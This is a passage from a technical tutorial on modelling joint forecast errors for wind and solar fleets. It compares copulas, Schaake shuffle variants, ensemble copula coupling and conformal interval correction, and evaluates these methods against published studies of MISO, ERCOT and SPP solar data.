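The simplest remedy is to estimate a smaller matrix. If only each hour's total matters, leaving out the correlations between hours reduces the wind farm problem from 13,728 dimensions to 286. The choice of estimator for the remaining matrix depends on the number of roughly independent samples per dimension and on how stable the errors are. The thresholds below are approximate.

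| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Stable errors, at least ten samples per dimension | Sample correlation matrix with light shrinkage |
| Stable errors, one to ten samples per dimension | Stronger shrinkage, towards the average correlation or a fitted covariance function |
| Fewer samples than dimensions, totals matter most | Factor model |
| Fewer samples than dimensions, local differences or hourly changes matter most | Covariance function or sparse precision matrix |
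| Slow drift | Forgetting update, with a memory of several samples per dimension |
| Rapid changes with weather or time of day | Model with few parameters that depend on those conditions |

Whatever the choice, the forecaster can check the matrix by comparing the variance it implies for the sum of the z values with the variance of that sum in past data, and can do the same for hourly changes. Past data estimate these few variances well even when they can't determine the whole matrix. If the implied variance of the sum is 20% too low and the history covers a year of independent days, the shortfall is too large to be chance, and the matrix should include more shared error.

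## When a normal dependence model is not enough

A covariance matrix can give the right variance for the total and still give the wrong probability that many sites fail on the same day. The matrix specifies only the correlations, and the rest of the dependence between sites comes from the Gaussian copula's assumption that the z values are jointly normal. Real errors may be more closely linked in shortfalls than in surpluses, or the links may vary with the type of weather. Extreme errors may also coincide more often than under a joint normal distribution.

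### Asymmetry and changing weather

Under a Gaussian copula, joint shortfalls and joint surpluses are equally likely. The Clayton copula,

C(u₁, u₂) = (u₁^(−θ) + u₂^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ),

links low values more closely than high ones. With θ = 1 it has the same Kendall rank correlation, 1/3, as a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5. (Kendall's measure compares pairs of days. It is the chance that both sites did better on the same day, minus the chance that they did better on different days.) When one site is in its lowest 5%, the other joins it 24% of the time under the Gaussian copula and 51% of the time under the Clayton. For the highest 5%, the figures are 24% and just under 10%. Someone who looked only at the rank correlation would see no difference between the two.

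The Clayton copula, however, is a poor fit for a fleet. Ruppert (2011) notes in *Copulas* that it belongs to a family in which every pair of variables has the same dependence, so it is most useful for two variables. With a single parameter, it can't link neighbouring plants more strongly than distant ones.

A fixed matrix also averages over different kinds of weather. Suppose two sites' errors are independent on half of days and have a correlation of 0.8 on the other half, when a front passes. The overall correlation is 0.4. When one site's error is in its lowest 1%, the other's is too 19% of the time, but a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.4 gives 9%. The errors are jointly normal on each kind of day, so the underestimate comes from using one matrix for both. If the forecaster can tell which kind of day is coming, letting the covariance depend on the weather solves the problem without a new copula.

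### Tail dependence

Tail dependence describes what happens at ever more extreme levels. If u₁ and u₂ are the PIT values of two sites, the coefficient of lower tail dependence is

λ = lim P(u₂ ≤ q | u₁ ≤ q) = lim C(q, q)/q, as q falls to 0.

The upper coefficient is the same limit for values above 1 − q, as q falls to 0. For a Gaussian copula both are zero unless ρ is exactly 1. For a t copula, which is the copula of a multivariate t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, Ruppert gives

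λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T is the distribution function of a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the number in brackets is −1.29, T is 0.127 and λ is about 0.25.

A coefficient of zero doesn't mean that extremes are independent at the levels that forecasters use. The next table shows how often the second site is below a given level when the first one is, with ρ = 0.5 for both copulas:

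| Level | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

At the 10% level, including correlation provides most of the improvement, and the choice of copula makes little difference. At the 1% level, the Gaussian copula is still far from independence, but a joint failure is more than twice as likely under the t copula as under the Gaussian. For a one-in-a-thousand event, it is about five times as likely.

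Generating scenarios from a t copula takes one more step than the Gaussian procedure. The forecaster draws correlated normal values z from N(0, R) as before, then draws a single number W from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom and multiplies every site's z by √(ν/W). The remaining steps are the same, except that the t distribution function with ν degrees of freedom replaces Φ. A small W enlarges the errors at all sites in that scenario, which is why extremes coincide.

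Because all sites share W, even uncorrelated sites have tail dependence. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0, λ is about 0.08. Pettere, Voronova and Zariņa (2018), in *Behaviour of multivariate tail dependence coefficients*, obtain λ = 0.25 with ν = 2 and a correlation of only 0.2. Such tail dependence may be reasonable for neighbouring farms but is hard to justify for plants a thousand kilometres apart. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, construct skewed and grouped versions that let dependence vary more between variables but need more parameters.

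Pairwise tail dependence coefficients also don't determine how a larger group behaves. Pettere and colleagues drew a million samples from a four-variable t distribution with ν = 2. The first and fourth variables had a correlation of 0.2, which gives a tail dependence coefficient of 0.25. The first variable exceeded its 99th percentile 4% of the time when the fourth was the only other variable to exceed its own, and 58% of the time when all three others did.

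Assuming tail dependence where there is none causes the opposite error, overestimating the risk of simultaneous extremes. Poon found strong evidence against tail dependence in the limit in daily stock market returns. Most of the joint extremes came from changes in volatility over time. The same may be true of weather errors. If the marginal forecasts widen on uncertain days, the PIT values already account for much of the change in volatility, and less tail dependence remains for the copula to model. Consistent with this, Ludkovski and colleagues found that tail dependence between Texas wind and solar sites was much weaker after conditioning on the forecast.

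### The Schaake shuffle

A forecaster can copy the dependence from past data instead of choosing a formula for it. Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2004) did this for rain and temperature forecasts in *The Schaake shuffle*. The forecaster picks one past day for each scenario, draws the same number of values from each marginal forecast, and arranges them in the same rank order as the observations from those days.

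The two solar plants used earlier to demonstrate the Gaussian copula can serve again. For four scenarios, the forecaster reads off the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% quantiles. These are about 19, 33, 46 and 58 MW for plant A and 17, 30, 46 and 68 MW for plant B. The ranks come from four past days, with 1 as the lowest:

| Past day | Past output of A (rank) | Past output of B (rank) | Scenario for A | Scenario for B | Total |
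|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (3) | 70 (4) | 46 | 68 | 114 |
| 2 | 15 (1) | 25 (2) | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| 3 | 62 (4) | 52 (3) | 58 | 46 | 104 |
| 4 | 30 (2) | 12 (1) | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Day 1 had A's third-lowest output and B's highest, so the first scenario combines A's third-lowest quantile with B's highest. Each plant keeps its four values, so the marginal forecasts don't change. The scenarios have the same Spearman rank correlation as the past days, here 0.6. They also keep any asymmetry in the past ranks, and the forecaster doesn't have to estimate a matrix.

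The method needs simultaneous observations from every site. A more serious weakness is that its ranks come from past outcomes, but a joint forecast needs the dependence between forecast errors. If the past days come from all seasons, the ranks for two solar plants will agree closely just because summer days are brighter than winter days. *COBASE* limits this effect by taking past days within two weeks of the forecast's calendar date. However, *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* points out that the standard shuffle ignores current and predicted weather.

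Two variants of the Schaake shuffle choose the past days more carefully. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) uses days on which the weather ensemble looked like today's. The usual criterion compares the ensemble's mean and standard deviation at every site. Besides observations, this requires an archive of past forecasts, which a new forecasting system won't have. The minimum-divergence version instead selects days whose observations fit today's marginal forecasts. Like the original shuffle, neither variant can produce a rank pattern that didn't occur on the selected days.

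### Ensemble copula coupling

Ensemble copula coupling takes the ranks from today's weather ensemble instead of from the past. If the ensemble has 50 runs, the forecaster takes 50 evenly spaced quantiles from each calibrated marginal forecast. The run with the highest wind speed at a site gets the highest quantile there, the run with the second-highest gets the second-highest quantile, and so on. The quantiles assigned to each run form one calibrated scenario.

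This comes closer to the dependence between errors than the Schaake shuffle does. All the runs forecast the same day, so they share the season and the expected weather and differ only in what is uncertain. If a front arrives early in some runs and late in others, the forecasts for sites along its path will shift together, and the pattern of dependence will change with the weather.

The method also works when there are too many quantities to estimate a covariance matrix. *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* gives the example of five weather variables on a 500 by 500 grid, at ten heights and 72 look-ahead times, which makes 900 million quantities. The method only needs to sort the 50 values of each quantity.

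Ensemble copula coupling assumes that the ensemble's runs are statistically interchangeable and that the differences between them have realistic dependence, so any mistakes in the ensemble's dependence carry over to the scenarios. A variant called dual ensemble copula coupling uses the correlations of past errors to correct the ranks. The number of scenarios also can't exceed the number of runs. The Austrian ensemble in *COBASE* had 17 runs, so the lowest quantile in any scenario was at the 5.6% level. Those runs also used different physics, so they were not interchangeable.

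### Reusing whole error vectors

A third nonparametric method stores the vector of PIT values for all sites and hours from every past forecast. To make a scenario, the forecaster picks a past day at random and, for each site and hour, reads tomorrow's marginal forecast at that day's PIT value. If a late front left 40 farms near their 5% quantiles on the chosen day, the scenario puts the same 40 farms near their 5% quantiles for tomorrow.

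Reusing past PIT values from all sites together reproduces asymmetry, delays between sites and joint extremes as they occurred. The method uses past errors, whereas the Schaake shuffle uses past outcomes. It needs a long record with no gaps and an unchanged set of sites, because a new farm has no past errors. If the PIT values aren't uniform, the scenarios won't match the marginal forecasts. Replacing them with evenly spaced values in the same rank order fixes this and makes the method a Schaake shuffle of errors.

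The drawback is that 365 past days give only 365 distinct scenarios, so the worst 1% of totals is estimated from about four of them. No scenario can combine the north's errors from a day last March with the south's from a day last June, even if the two regions are unrelated. Clark, Hay and Gangopadhyay, in *Use of a weather generator to disaggregate seasonal forecasts*, get more variety by resampling pieces of the historical weather record and then reordering them to restore the links between stations, variables and days.

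### Vine copulas

A vine copula builds the joint distribution from copulas for two variables at a time. For three wind farms in a row, the density of the joint copula can be written as

c(west, middle) × c(middle, east) × c(west, east | middle).

The third factor describes the dependence that remains between the outer farms once the middle farm's value is known. Each factor can come from a different family, so the first could be a t copula and the second a Clayton. To generate a scenario, the forecaster draws the western farm's value, then the middle farm's given the western one, then the eastern farm's given both.

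With n variables, the first level (or "tree") has n − 1 pairs, the next has n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. Truncation keeps the first few trees and treats the remaining pairs as independent. In the earlier example of three farms with normal errors and correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36, the outer farms are independent given the middle one, so the first tree is enough.

#### The New England study

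*Truncated Copula-based Scenario Generation to Model Spatiotemporal Correlations of Wind and Solar* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a truncated vine for 37 wind and 62 solar units in New England over 36 hours. A full vine for these 3,564 variables would have 3,563 trees and more than 6.3 million pairs. The paper fits a Weibull distribution to the 10%, 50% and 90% forecast quantiles of each wind unit, and a beta distribution to those of each solar unit.

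Liu and colleagues decided where to truncate by adding one tree at a time and tracking the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalizes each parameter. The criterion stopped improving after about 26 trees. Truncating there keeps about 92,000 pairs, or 1.5% of the total. In the later trees, nearly all the Kendall correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

Liu and colleagues then compared the vine with a Gaussian copula for two neighbouring wind units. They measured how often one unit was above its 95%, 97% or 99% quantile when the other was above its own. In the vine's scenarios, this share was usually more than 80% and rose towards 100% at higher quantiles. In the Gaussian copula's scenarios, it was much lower and fell at higher quantiles. They conclude that the vine captures tail dependence more accurately.

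The comparison doesn't establish that. It shows that the vine produces more joint extremes, but includes no matching figure for the real units and no score on later data. The vine also describes the units' past power output rather than their forecast errors. Two neighbouring farms reach full output together whenever the wind is strong, which creates upper tail dependence in output even if the strong wind was forecast. Combining that dependence with forecast marginals may exaggerate how often both farms produce more than forecast.

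The truncation rule also calls for some caution. Liu and colleagues removed more than six million pairs, and correlations that are negligible in a single pair, such as 0.05, can add up in a total. Whether they do depends on how much of the shared error the first 26 trees pass on. Comparing the variance of the fleet total in the scenarios with its variance in past data would show whether the removed correlations matter.

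Bessa (2016), in *On the Quality of the Gaussian Copula for Multi-temporal Decision-making Problems*, compared a Gaussian copula with a vine copula benchmark for scenarios of wind generation over successive hours, and found that the Gaussian copula was good enough if it had a suitable covariance matrix. This doesn't contradict the result from Liu and colleagues, because they looked at the extremes of neighbouring units and Bessa looked at the dependence between look-ahead times. The condition about the matrix matters because a forecaster who replaces a badly estimated Gaussian copula with a vine may credit the vine with an improvement that a better matrix would also have brought.

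### Comparisons on weather data

*Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* includes a test of the reordering methods and the Gaussian copula on 48-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed and temperature at 24 German stations, from April to December 2016. Each method produced 50 scenarios. The table shows how well each method captured the dependence between stations relative to the minimum-divergence Schaake shuffle, with positive numbers indicating improvement. The energy score measures how far the scenarios as a whole are from the outcome, and the variogram score measures errors in the differences between pairs of stations.

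| Method | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble copula coupling | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| Schaake shuffle, similar days | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| Schaake shuffle, random days | −0.8% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian copula, ranks only | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Gaussian copula, random draws | −2.1% | −1.6% |
| Optimised ranks, updated daily | +4.0% | +3.7% |

The two Gaussian rows use the same kind of dependence model. In the "ranks only" version, which *COBASE* introduced, the forecaster draws from the copula, keeps only the ranks of the draws and assigns evenly spaced quantiles to those ranks. This halved the Gaussian copula's deficit on the energy score and cut it by more than two thirds on the variogram score. Much of the normal model's apparent failure is therefore sampling noise in the marginals, which matters with 50 scenarios and would mostly disappear with thousands.

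The last row shows the study's own method. It starts from the ranks of past observations and repeatedly swaps two ranks at a randomly chosen station, keeping each swap that improves the energy and variogram scores on past forecasts. It tries 50,000 swaps, then makes small daily updates. Its lead is real because the test period came after the training period, but the method was trained on the same two scores that the table reports. It also beat the minimum-divergence shuffle on a third score, which depends on the covariance matrix. However, versions of the method trained on the uncalibrated ensemble did worse than the shuffle on that score.

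#### An independent baseline that may not be independent

The study also includes a baseline, EMOS-Q, which did 7.8% worse than the reference on the energy score and 9.5% worse on the variogram score. EMOS-Q takes the same 50 evenly spaced quantiles at every station and doesn't reorder them. If they stay in ascending order, every station is at the same quantile level in each scenario. The baseline would then assume perfect dependence, although the study describes it as independent, and its scores would not be the strong argument for modelling dependence that an independent baseline's would be.

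An appendix contains a better test of independence for wind speed, which randomly shuffles the ranks at each of 129 stations. The optimised ranks beat these random ones by 1.1% on the energy score and 7.6% on the variogram score. They beat the minimum-divergence shuffle, the best standard method in that test, by at least 1.1% and by 7.8%. On these two scores, the standard methods were no better than independence for German wind speeds. One possible reason is that the study calibrated all stations with a single set of parameters, which leaves each station's own bias in the errors and may hide the errors that stations have in common.

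#### Thirty days against four years

The Gaussian copula did better in *COBASE*, which compared the methods on three groups of three Austrian stations and on temperature and dew point at six Dutch stations. The ranks-only Gaussian copula was the best method for the Austrian group on mountain peaks. In the other two Austrian groups, it beat ensemble copula coupling and the ordinary Schaake shuffle but came slightly behind the similar-days version of the shuffle. In the Netherlands, it had the best energy score, while ensemble copula coupling had the best variogram score.

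The Gaussian copula achieved this with much less data. It used the 30 days before each forecast, while both Schaake methods could choose from about four years, including dates after the forecast that a real forecaster wouldn't have had. But these problems had at most 12 variables. In the German wind test, the copula had 60 days of data for 129 stations, too few for an invertible sample matrix, so its weaker results there may be due as much to estimation as to the normal assumption. Temperature is also close to normally distributed, and *COBASE* warns that other copulas may do better for wind speed and rain.

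### Learned generators

A Gaussian copula turns independent normal values into a scenario with a fixed formula. A normalizing flow replaces the formula with a neural network that also runs in reverse. Running a past outcome x backwards gives the normal values z that would have produced it, and the density of x follows from

log p(x) = log φ(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where φ is the density of independent standard normal values and the last term accounts for stretching. Training adjusts the network until past outcomes have high density. A Gaussian copula is the special case in which the network only mixes the values with a Cholesky factor and then bends each one with its own curve.

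To train a diffusion model, the forecaster adds noise to past examples and fits a network to remove it. The network then generates a scenario by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Both kinds of model can take today's weather forecast as an input, so they can represent asymmetry and changing dependence without the forecaster specifying a form for either.

*Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) applies learned generators to the same task as the reordering methods, starting from an existing weather ensemble. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* notes that the flexibility of such networks usually requires more data, more computation and more design choices. For a power fleet, the main limit is the number of days on record. A thousand plants with hourly data provide millions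 of numbers a year, but these cover only 365 days of regional weather and perhaps a handful of storms that were badly forecast. A network trained on this record has no more evidence about joint extremes than a Gaussian copula fitted to it. Yi and Seo's network, which learned correlations but kept the normal distribution, ran into a similar limit with rare hot and dry conditions.

Global weather models have far more training data. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a model that learns joint structure from training on marginal forecasts alone. A score computed separately for each place can't distinguish correlated scenarios from independent ones, so the structure has to come from the way the model is built. For example, if the model generates the whole map from a few random numbers, neighbouring places can't vary independently.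 An energy forecaster could use the scenarios from such a model as the ensemble in ensemble copula coupling, but would still have to check that the dependence is realistic for power output.

### Choosing between simple and flexible models

In *Uncertainty quantification for critical energy systems during compound extremes via BMW-GAM*, Krock, Mann and Zhou (2026) simulated temperature, wind speed and sunlight at 2,841 places and 33 times during a five-day winter storm in the north-eastern United States. Their Gaussian copula covers 281,259 variables with only five dependence parameters: three correlations between the weather variables, one range for distance and one for time. The model multiplies the effects of weather variable, distance and time, so the computer never has to store the full correlation matrix.

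Krock and colleagues modelled extreme weather with a copula that has no tail dependence. That choice is easier to justify because they fitted the marginal distributions to the storm itself, so the cold is already in the marginals at every place and the copula only has to describe variation around it. The simulations matched the original data well on correlation over time and distance, but those checks concern ordinary variation and don't show whether the largest deviations coincide often enough.

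Few forecasters have enough data from a single pair of sites to distinguish a Gaussian copula from a t copula. With a correlation of 0.5, both sites should be in their lowest 5% on about 4 days a year under a Gaussian copula and 6 days under a t copula with ν = 4. The yearly count has a standard deviation of about 2 days, so one year of data is not enough. Over ten years the expected counts are 44 and 62, a difference of more than two standard deviations. Pooling many pairs of sites helps less than it would if the pairs were independent, because the same few storms affect them all.

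It is therefore sensible to start with a Gaussian copula and count the past days on which, say, a third of the sites were in their lowest 5% at once. If such days are clearly rarer in the scenarios, the first change to try is letting the marginal forecasts and the matrix respond to the weather. A t copula adds only one parameter, and with several years of complete records, reusing whole error vectors avoids having to choose a formula. Vines and learned generators make sense when the record is long enough to set aside some bad days for testing. The check is worth doing even if the Gaussian copula is likely to be kept, because that copula can do worse than assuming independence, as it did in a stress test described later.

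## Checking forecasts of a total against the naive baselines

The simplest test of a joint forecast uses only the total. The forecaster adds up the sites' values in each scenario, takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of these totals as a 90% interval, and repeats this for every hour of a period not used to fit the model. About 90% of the actual totals should fall inside their intervals. The forecaster then does the same with the independent and summed-quantile baselines. All three methods use the same site forecasts, so any difference in their results comes from the assumed dependence.

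To rank the methods, a forecaster needs a score that combines coverage and width. Coverage alone isn't enough because an interval from zero to full capacity covers every outcome, and choosing by width alone would favor the narrowest intervals even though they may miss most outcomes.

### The Winkler score

For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the Winkler score is

W = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval),

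where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower is better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each megawatt outside the interval costs as much as 20 megawatts of width.

In the first section's example of two plants, the correct 90% interval for the total ran from 48 to 152 MW. If the plants together produce 100 MW, the score is the width, 104. If they produce 40 MW, it is 104 + 20 × 8 = 264. The independent interval, from 58 to 142 MW, scores 84 in the first case and 444 in the second.

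The factor 2/α makes the true quantiles the best choice. Raising the upper end u by 1 MW adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above it. These effects balance on average when the outcome exceeds u with probability α/2, so for a 90% interval u is the 95% quantile. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues recommend scores of this kind for COVID-19 forecasts and point out that the score splits into the width and separate penalties for outcomes below and above the interval. Unequal penalties are a sign that the forecasts are biased.

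For the earlier fleet of 100 sites with a correlation of 0.1, normal errors give these long-run averages:

| 90% interval for the total | Width (MW) | Coverage | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 329 | 38% | 2,948 |
| Correct correlation | 1,086 | 90% | 1,362 |
| Summed quantiles | 3,290 | Nearly 100% | 3,290 |

Both baselines score more than twice as badly as the correct interval, one because the total falls outside its interval too often and the other because its interval is too wide.

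### One month of solar forecasts in the Midwest

Moradi and colleagues (2025) compared a Gaussian copula with both baselines for the 751 MISO solar sites. They fitted the copula to day-ahead forecasts from January to November 2019 and tested it on December. They reported coverage and width but no Winkler score.

| Nominal level | Independent: coverage | Width (MW) | Copula: coverage | Width (MW) | Summed quantiles: coverage | Width (MW) |
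|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.7% | 874 | 78.2% | 7,438 | 97.2% | 14,727 |
| 80% | 10.9% | 676 | 69.7% | 5,770 | 90.3% | 11,625 |
| 70% | 9.3% | 544 | 59.7% | 4,731 | 85.9% | 9,094 |
| 60% | 7.3% | 440 | 50.4% | 3,849 | 80.2% | 7,404 |

The independent intervals were too narrow at every time of day, and the 90% interval never covered more than 30% of outcomes. The summed-quantile intervals were too wide. Between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., even the 60% interval contained every outcome.

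The copula's coverage was about ten points too low at all four levels, and a single hour may account for nearly all of that. Moradi and colleagues report that the forecasts consistently missed the actual output shortly before sunset, and that the copula's coverage was close to zero at 3 p.m. If the test included eight hours a day, with perfect calibration in seven and zero coverage in the eighth, average coverage at the four levels would be 79%, 70%, 61% and 53%, very close to the measured values. Changing the correlation matrix could not have fixed that hour, because the site forecasts themselves were wrong.

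The test covers only one month. If the hours of each day all fell inside the interval or all fell outside it, chance alone could move the coverage of a correct 90% interval by about ten points in either direction. That is far too little to explain the independent baseline's shortfall, but it makes the exact size of the copula's shortfall uncertain.

In the table, the copula's 90% interval had almost the same width and coverage as the summed-quantile 60% interval. An operator who had noticed from past data that the summed-quantile 60% interval covers about 80% of outcomes could have relabelled it and done as well. So for a single total, much of the copula's benefit is that it gives the right width for each stated probability, which other methods can also do.

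### Six months in three power systems

*CoCopula* tested the Gaussian copula over a longer period and a wider area. Moradi and colleagues added 226 sites in the area of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, and 172 in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains. They used the first half of the year to estimate the correlations and tested the forecasts from July to December, updating the correlations every month. The year was 2018 for ERCOT and 2019 for the other two. Widths and Winkler scores here are percentages of each fleet's capacity, for 90% intervals:

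| System | Independent: coverage | Width | Winkler score | Copula: coverage | Width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | 12.7% | 1.0 | 37.6 | 65.5% | 9.6 | 16.8 |
| ERCOT | 14.5% | 1.9 | 97.2 | 60.9% | 13.0 | 47.3 |
| SPP | 25.7% | 1.9 | 38.4 | 59.6% | 6.1 | 25.2 |

Adding correlation closed between half and two thirds of the gap to 90% coverage, and it cut the Winkler score by a third in SPP and by about half in the other two systems. In Texas, the interval's width made up only 1.9 of the independent baseline's 97.2 points. The other 95.3 were penalties for misses, so actual output lay outside the interval by an average of 4.8% of fleet capacity, counting hits as zero.

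The study didn't include the summed-quantile baseline, so it can't show whether the uncorrected copula beats that one on the Winkler score.

#### Mostly plants that don't exist yet

Both studies use forecasts from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). *Solar, Wind, and Load Forecasting Dataset for MISO, NYISO, and SPP* (Bryce, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes how NREL produced the data for two of the three systems. NREL calculated the "actual" output by running sunlight estimates from its national solar radiation database through a model of each plant, rather than taking it from meters. Planned projects, some of which may never be built, make up 98% of the MISO solar capacity. For ERCOT, NREL lists 22 existing solar sites and 204 proposed ones.

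This probably affects the correlations, because real plants have equipment failures and other local problems that the plant model may leave out, and these would make errors less correlated. Bryce and colleagues also placed planned projects without exact coordinates at the centre of their county, so two such projects in one county would share the same weather. The finding that assuming independence fails badly should still hold for a metered fleet, but the exact coverage figures may not.

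### Why the copula's intervals were too narrow

The copula leaves the site forecasts unchanged, and those forecasts were poor. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025) checked each site separately and found that the 90% intervals covered, on average, 71% of outcomes at MISO sites, 59% at SPP sites and 48% at ERCOT sites. Bryce and colleagues had called the day-ahead forecasts reliable, but they relied on average error measures for a few selected sites and did not report the coverage of the day-ahead intervals.

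A simple calculation suggests that these faults are large enough to explain most of the shortfall. If errors are normal, the correlations are right, and every site's forecast is too narrow by the same factor, then the fleet interval is also too narrow by that factor, and fleet coverage should equal site coverage. In SPP the two are nearly identical, at 60% and 59%. In MISO fleet coverage is somewhat lower than site coverage, at 66% against 71%. In ERCOT it is higher, at 61% against 48%, perhaps because some of the sites' errors are local biases that cancel in the total. The test periods differ, so the match can only be rough.

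The drop in both site and fleet coverage around sunrise and sunset points to the same cause. Moradi and colleagues caution that errors in the estimated dependence may also have contributed. One way to separate the two causes would be to recalibrate every site, re-estimate the copula and see how much of the shortfall remains. *CoCopula* doesn't include that experiment, but the same group had shown that recalibration raised average site coverage in ERCOT from 48% to 90%, with intervals more than twice as wide.

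### Correcting the intervals with past misses

Instead of repairing the site forecasts, *CoCopula* corrects the fleet interval afterwards with conformal prediction, which adjusts new intervals according to how far past ones missed. The basic version has three steps:

1. For each past hour, compute the score s = max(l − y, y − u), where y is the actual total. If the interval was 4,000 to 6,000 MW and output was 6,300 MW, the score is 300. If output was 4,500 MW, well inside the interval, the score is −500.
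2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 past hours and a 90% target, this is the 90th.
3. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by that score. If it is 400, an interval from 5,000 to 7,000 MW becomes 4,600 to 7,400 MW. A negative score narrows the interval.

The new hour's score is not yet known. If it is equally likely to take any position among the 100 scores, it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past score, in which case the outcome falls inside the corrected interval. This argument assumes that the new hour is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that the order in which the hours occurred carries no information about their scores. It holds even if the errors aren't normal or the copula is wrong.

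Solar forecasts don't meet this condition, because their errors at noon in July differ from those at dusk in December. The basic version raised coverage to between 88% and 90%, but at any one time it adds the same number of megawatts to every hour's interval, so it widens some intervals too much and others too little.

#### Giving similar hours more weight

Context-aware conformal prediction, the version in *CoCopula*, gives more weight to past hours that resemble the hour being forecast. It describes each hour by the date, the time of day, the position between sunrise and sunset, and the fleet's output in each hour of the previous day. In the main variant, a past hour at distance d from the new one in these features gets the weight exp(−γd²). With γ = 1, the weight is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. Moradi and colleagues chose γ each week using the previous week's Winkler score.

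The correction is now the smallest past score for which the hours with scores up to that value carry 90% of the total weight. The hour being forecast also gets a share of the weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. If there are too few similar hours, the past hours together carry less than 90% of the weight and the interval becomes infinite. This evidently didn't happen in *CoCopula*, since all the average widths are finite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) reports the share of infinite intervals separately for this reason, and recommends the Winkler score when exchangeability fails.

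The weighting can narrow some intervals while widening others. In their study of the method, Moradi and colleagues applied it to NREL's direct forecasts of fleet output, with weather forecasts as additional features. The corrected SPP intervals were wider in the morning and evening and often narrower around midday. In MISO, the average interval became 29% narrower while coverage rose from 82% to 92%. This was possible only because the original intervals were too wide at some hours and too narrow at others.

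#### Results after correction

The next table compares the corrected copula intervals with direct forecasts of fleet output. Each cell gives the coverage of the 90% interval, followed by the Winkler score as a percentage of capacity.

| Method | MISO | ERCOT | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, uncorrected | 65.5%, 16.8 | 60.9%, 47.3 | 59.6%, 25.2 |
| Copula, same correction for all hours | 88.5%, 14.6 | 90.4%, 30.1 | 88.4%, 18.1 |
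| Copula, similar hours weighted (*CoCopula*) | 94.0%, 12.3 | 92.8%, 29.2 | 93.7%, 13.7 |
| Direct forecast, uncorrected | 80.9%, 14.0 | 75.0%, 34.9 | 80.9%, 17.6 |
| Direct forecast, similar hours weighted | 94.9%, 12.1 | 92.1%, 28.8 | 95.5%, 14.6 |

Compared with the uniform correction, weighting similar hours improved the copula's Winkler score by 16% in MISO and 25% in SPP, but by only 3% in ERCOT. Coverage of 93% to 94% is slightly above the target, so the intervals could have been a little narrower. The correction was much larger where the site forecasts were worst. It widened the average interval by 18% in MISO and doubled it in SPP and ERCOT.

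Forecasting the total directly doesn't guarantee calibration either. The direct forecasts' 90% intervals covered only 75% to 81% of outcomes. After the same correction, the two approaches were nearly equal. At the 90% level, *CoCopula* scored about 2% worse than the corrected direct forecast in MISO and ERCOT and 6% better in SPP. Moradi and colleagues conclude that an operator with only site forecasts can do about as well as one with a dedicated fleet forecast. The evidence supports this for solar totals if the operator has several months of past site forecasts and output.

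It is less clear how much of this success is due to the copula, because the study doesn't apply the correction to the independent baseline or to summed quantiles. A correction that adds 3,000 MW to both ends of an interval can make up for a missing correlation as well as for a bad site forecast, and the December comparison showed that summed quantiles can match the copula once they are relabeled. An independent baseline with the weighted correction might therefore have come close to *CoCopula*. That control would take little computation, and it is worth trying before estimating 281,625 correlations if only one total needs intervals.

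#### The scenarios stay as they were

The correction changes the endpoints of the interval for one total but not the underlying scenarios, so summing them again gives the old interval, with 60% to 66% coverage. An operator who uses these scenarios to schedule power plants or check the flow on a transmission line still underestimates the risk.

The corrected interval doesn't determine how to repair the scenarios either. If it is 1,000 MW wider at each end, the missing variation could come from all the sites or from a few large ones in one region, and the operator can't tell which from past totals. The operator can correct other quantities in the same way, such as a state's total or the change from one hour to the next, but each needs its own past intervals and outcomes. Recalibrating the sites before drawing the scenarios takes more work but improves all of these quantities at once.

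### Working back from widths to correlations

The widths also give a rough estimate of the average correlation in the copula. If all sites have equally uncertain forecasts and interval widths are proportional to standard deviations, the variance formula for totals implies

(copula width / independent width)² = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

In MISO, the copula interval is 9.6 times as wide as the independent one. The square is about 92, and (92 − 1)/750 is only 0.12. The same calculation for all three systems gives:

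| System | Sites | Width ratio | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | 751 | 9.6 | 0.12 |
| ERCOT | 226 | 6.7 | 0.20 |
| SPP | 172 | 3.2 | 0.05 |

The MISO sites differ greatly in size, however. According to Bryce and colleagues, the 376 existing plants have an average capacity of 3.7 MW and the 375 planned ones 150 MW. The small plants add to the number of sites but almost nothing to the variance of the total, so dividing by 750 makes the correlation look too small.

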